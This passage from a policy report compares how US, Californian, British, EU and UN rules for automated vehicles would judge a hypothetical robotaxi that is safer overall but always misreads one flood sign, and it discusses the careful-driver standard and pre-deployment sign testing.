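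The second text, a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs, has less direct force. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and must give written notice if it decides it can't. China has said its national rules will build on the text and add more detailed provisions, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

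Under Regulation No. 185, a national approval authority would decide whether to approve a car, as it does in the European system. The car must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, it must perform the whole driving task within its operating domain, obey traffic rules and cope with normal, critical and failure situations. Records of the negotiations in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) show that the authority will rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark.

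Proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs gives a company some freedom in how it compares its car with a careful driver. The company may compare the car with a reference driver, start from the behaviours expected of one, or combine the two. The guidance doesn't rank these methods, but the company should explain how it applies the concept of a careful driver and take national differences into account.

This flexibility makes sense because, as Hoss and colleagues noted, nobody can fully specify perception. But it means two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same car. The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN texts as the beginning of a framework rather than a final validation of the technology. The forum's working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

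### A safe car that can't read one sign

Suppose a new robotaxi has 80% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers on the same streets, or about 0.76 per million miles instead of 3.8. Once per million miles, it encounters the red flood sign from the earlier examples. It always misclassifies the sign as a stop sign, so it stops and then drives on towards the water.

If one such mistake in 100 injures somebody, these mistakes cause 0.01 injury crashes per million miles, just over 1% of the car's total. Even if careful drivers have half as many crashes as average ones, the car crashes much less often than they do. But the car never turns back at this sign, as nearly every careful driver would.

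"At least as safe as a careful and competent driver" can be read as a standard for total harm or for how the car handles each situation. A car that causes far less harm overall than a careful driver but handles some situations worse would meet the first standard and fail the second. Koopman's argument that a good average shouldn't excuse a specific failure supports the second reading. The first has the advantage that nobody has to decide how finely to divide driving into situations, because any car will do worse than a careful human in some situation if the categories are narrow enough.

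The texts give different amounts of guidance on signs, tampering and the limits of the operating domain.

| System | Signs and traffic rules | Altered signs | Leaving the operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No standard | No standard | No standard |
| California's 2018 rules | Company certifies that the car follows traffic law | Company certifies defences against cyber-attacks | Company certifies that the car can't drive itself there |
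| Britain | Acceptably low risk of an infraction | Not named in the draft's five themes | Authorisation covers only stated places and circumstances |
| European Union | Car obeys the rules of the country it is in | General cybersecurity requirements | Car recognises the limit and can stop safely |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Car obeys traffic rules | Left largely to the safety case | Company defines the domain and plans a fallback |

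US federal law allows the robotaxi to begin service immediately. If NHTSA later learns of the robotaxi's mistake with the flood sign, it can treat that mistake as a defect, and the low crash rate would be a poor defence. Waymo had to recall its cars after the San Antonio flood, despite its good overall record.

In California, a company that knows about the mistake can't honestly certify that its car follows traffic law wherever it operates, but it could still get a permit by excluding the roads where the sign stands. If the company doesn't know, the DMV would probably grant the permit, since 100,000 miles of testing have about a 10% chance of bringing the car to even one such sign.

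The outcome of Britain's test is harder to predict. The car would make roads safer overall, which satisfies the second aim of the Act, but whether its risk of an infraction is acceptably low depends on how the government measures that risk. One failure per million miles sounds low, but the same car fails at every flood sign, which sounds unacceptable. The Act doesn't specify which measure to use. The draft principles suggest measuring failures per sign, because they describe how a driver behaves and treat obeying traffic rules as a separate theme.

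In the European Union, the authority must decide whether the flood sign is one of the "relevant scenarios". If it is, the car should fail, since it breaks the highway code and drives into a known hazard. The car could still meet the indicative limit on deaths, as long as its other failures killed few enough people. If one mistake in 1,000 killed somebody, mistakes at the sign would cause one death per billion miles, just under a third of what the limit allows at 30 mph. An authority could also miss the sign if it were used only in another member state.

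Under the UN regulation, much depends on the company's safety case. A company that relies on comparisons with a reference driver could present strong evidence without including the sign in any scenario. A company that lists the behaviours of a careful driver would have more reason to include obeying road closures. An authority can ask the first company for more evidence, but the proposed guidance wouldn't require the authority to prefer the second company's method.

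None of these systems gives a clear rule for altered signs. Cybersecurity requirements mostly concern access to a vehicle's electronics, which putting stickers on a stop sign doesn't involve. The careful driver standard is more useful here. A careful driver recognises a stop sign with a few stickers on it, so a car that drives past without stopping falls below the standard. If someone has stolen the sign and nothing else shows that drivers must stop, a careful driver might miss the junction too, and the standard gives no reason to expect more of the car.

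### What approval in advance can catch

Approval before deployment protects the public from faults that are common or that somebody has thought of. It protects them much less from a car misreading a sign that it sees once per million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week will see about four such signs in its first week, while a test car may never see one. This is a good argument for monitoring cars in service, which both the British and UN systems include. But monitoring works only if someone notices the mistake, and the public bears the risk until then.

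Waiting for approval also delays the benefits. If a robotaxi would prevent three injury crashes per million miles, a six-month delay for a fleet that would drive 50 million miles a year means about 75 more injury crashes. Delaying the fleet over a fault that causes one injury per 100 million miles would therefore cause far more injuries than it prevents, unless the review finds other faults or the company can exclude the affected roads and start anyway.

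A test can include signs that a car would rarely meet on the road. Governments publish catalogues of their official signs, so an authority could require a company to test its car on every sign that applies in the proposed operating domain. Testing 500 signs ten times each would take 5,000 runs, many of which could use simulation or recorded sensor data. Ten clean runs would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for a particular sign, but a car that misreads a sign every time would fail on the first run. Such a test would have caught the problem with the flood sign if it was in the catalogue. It wouldn't cover a hand-painted board or a sign introduced the following month, so the authority would also need to see how the car responds when it doesn't recognise a sign.
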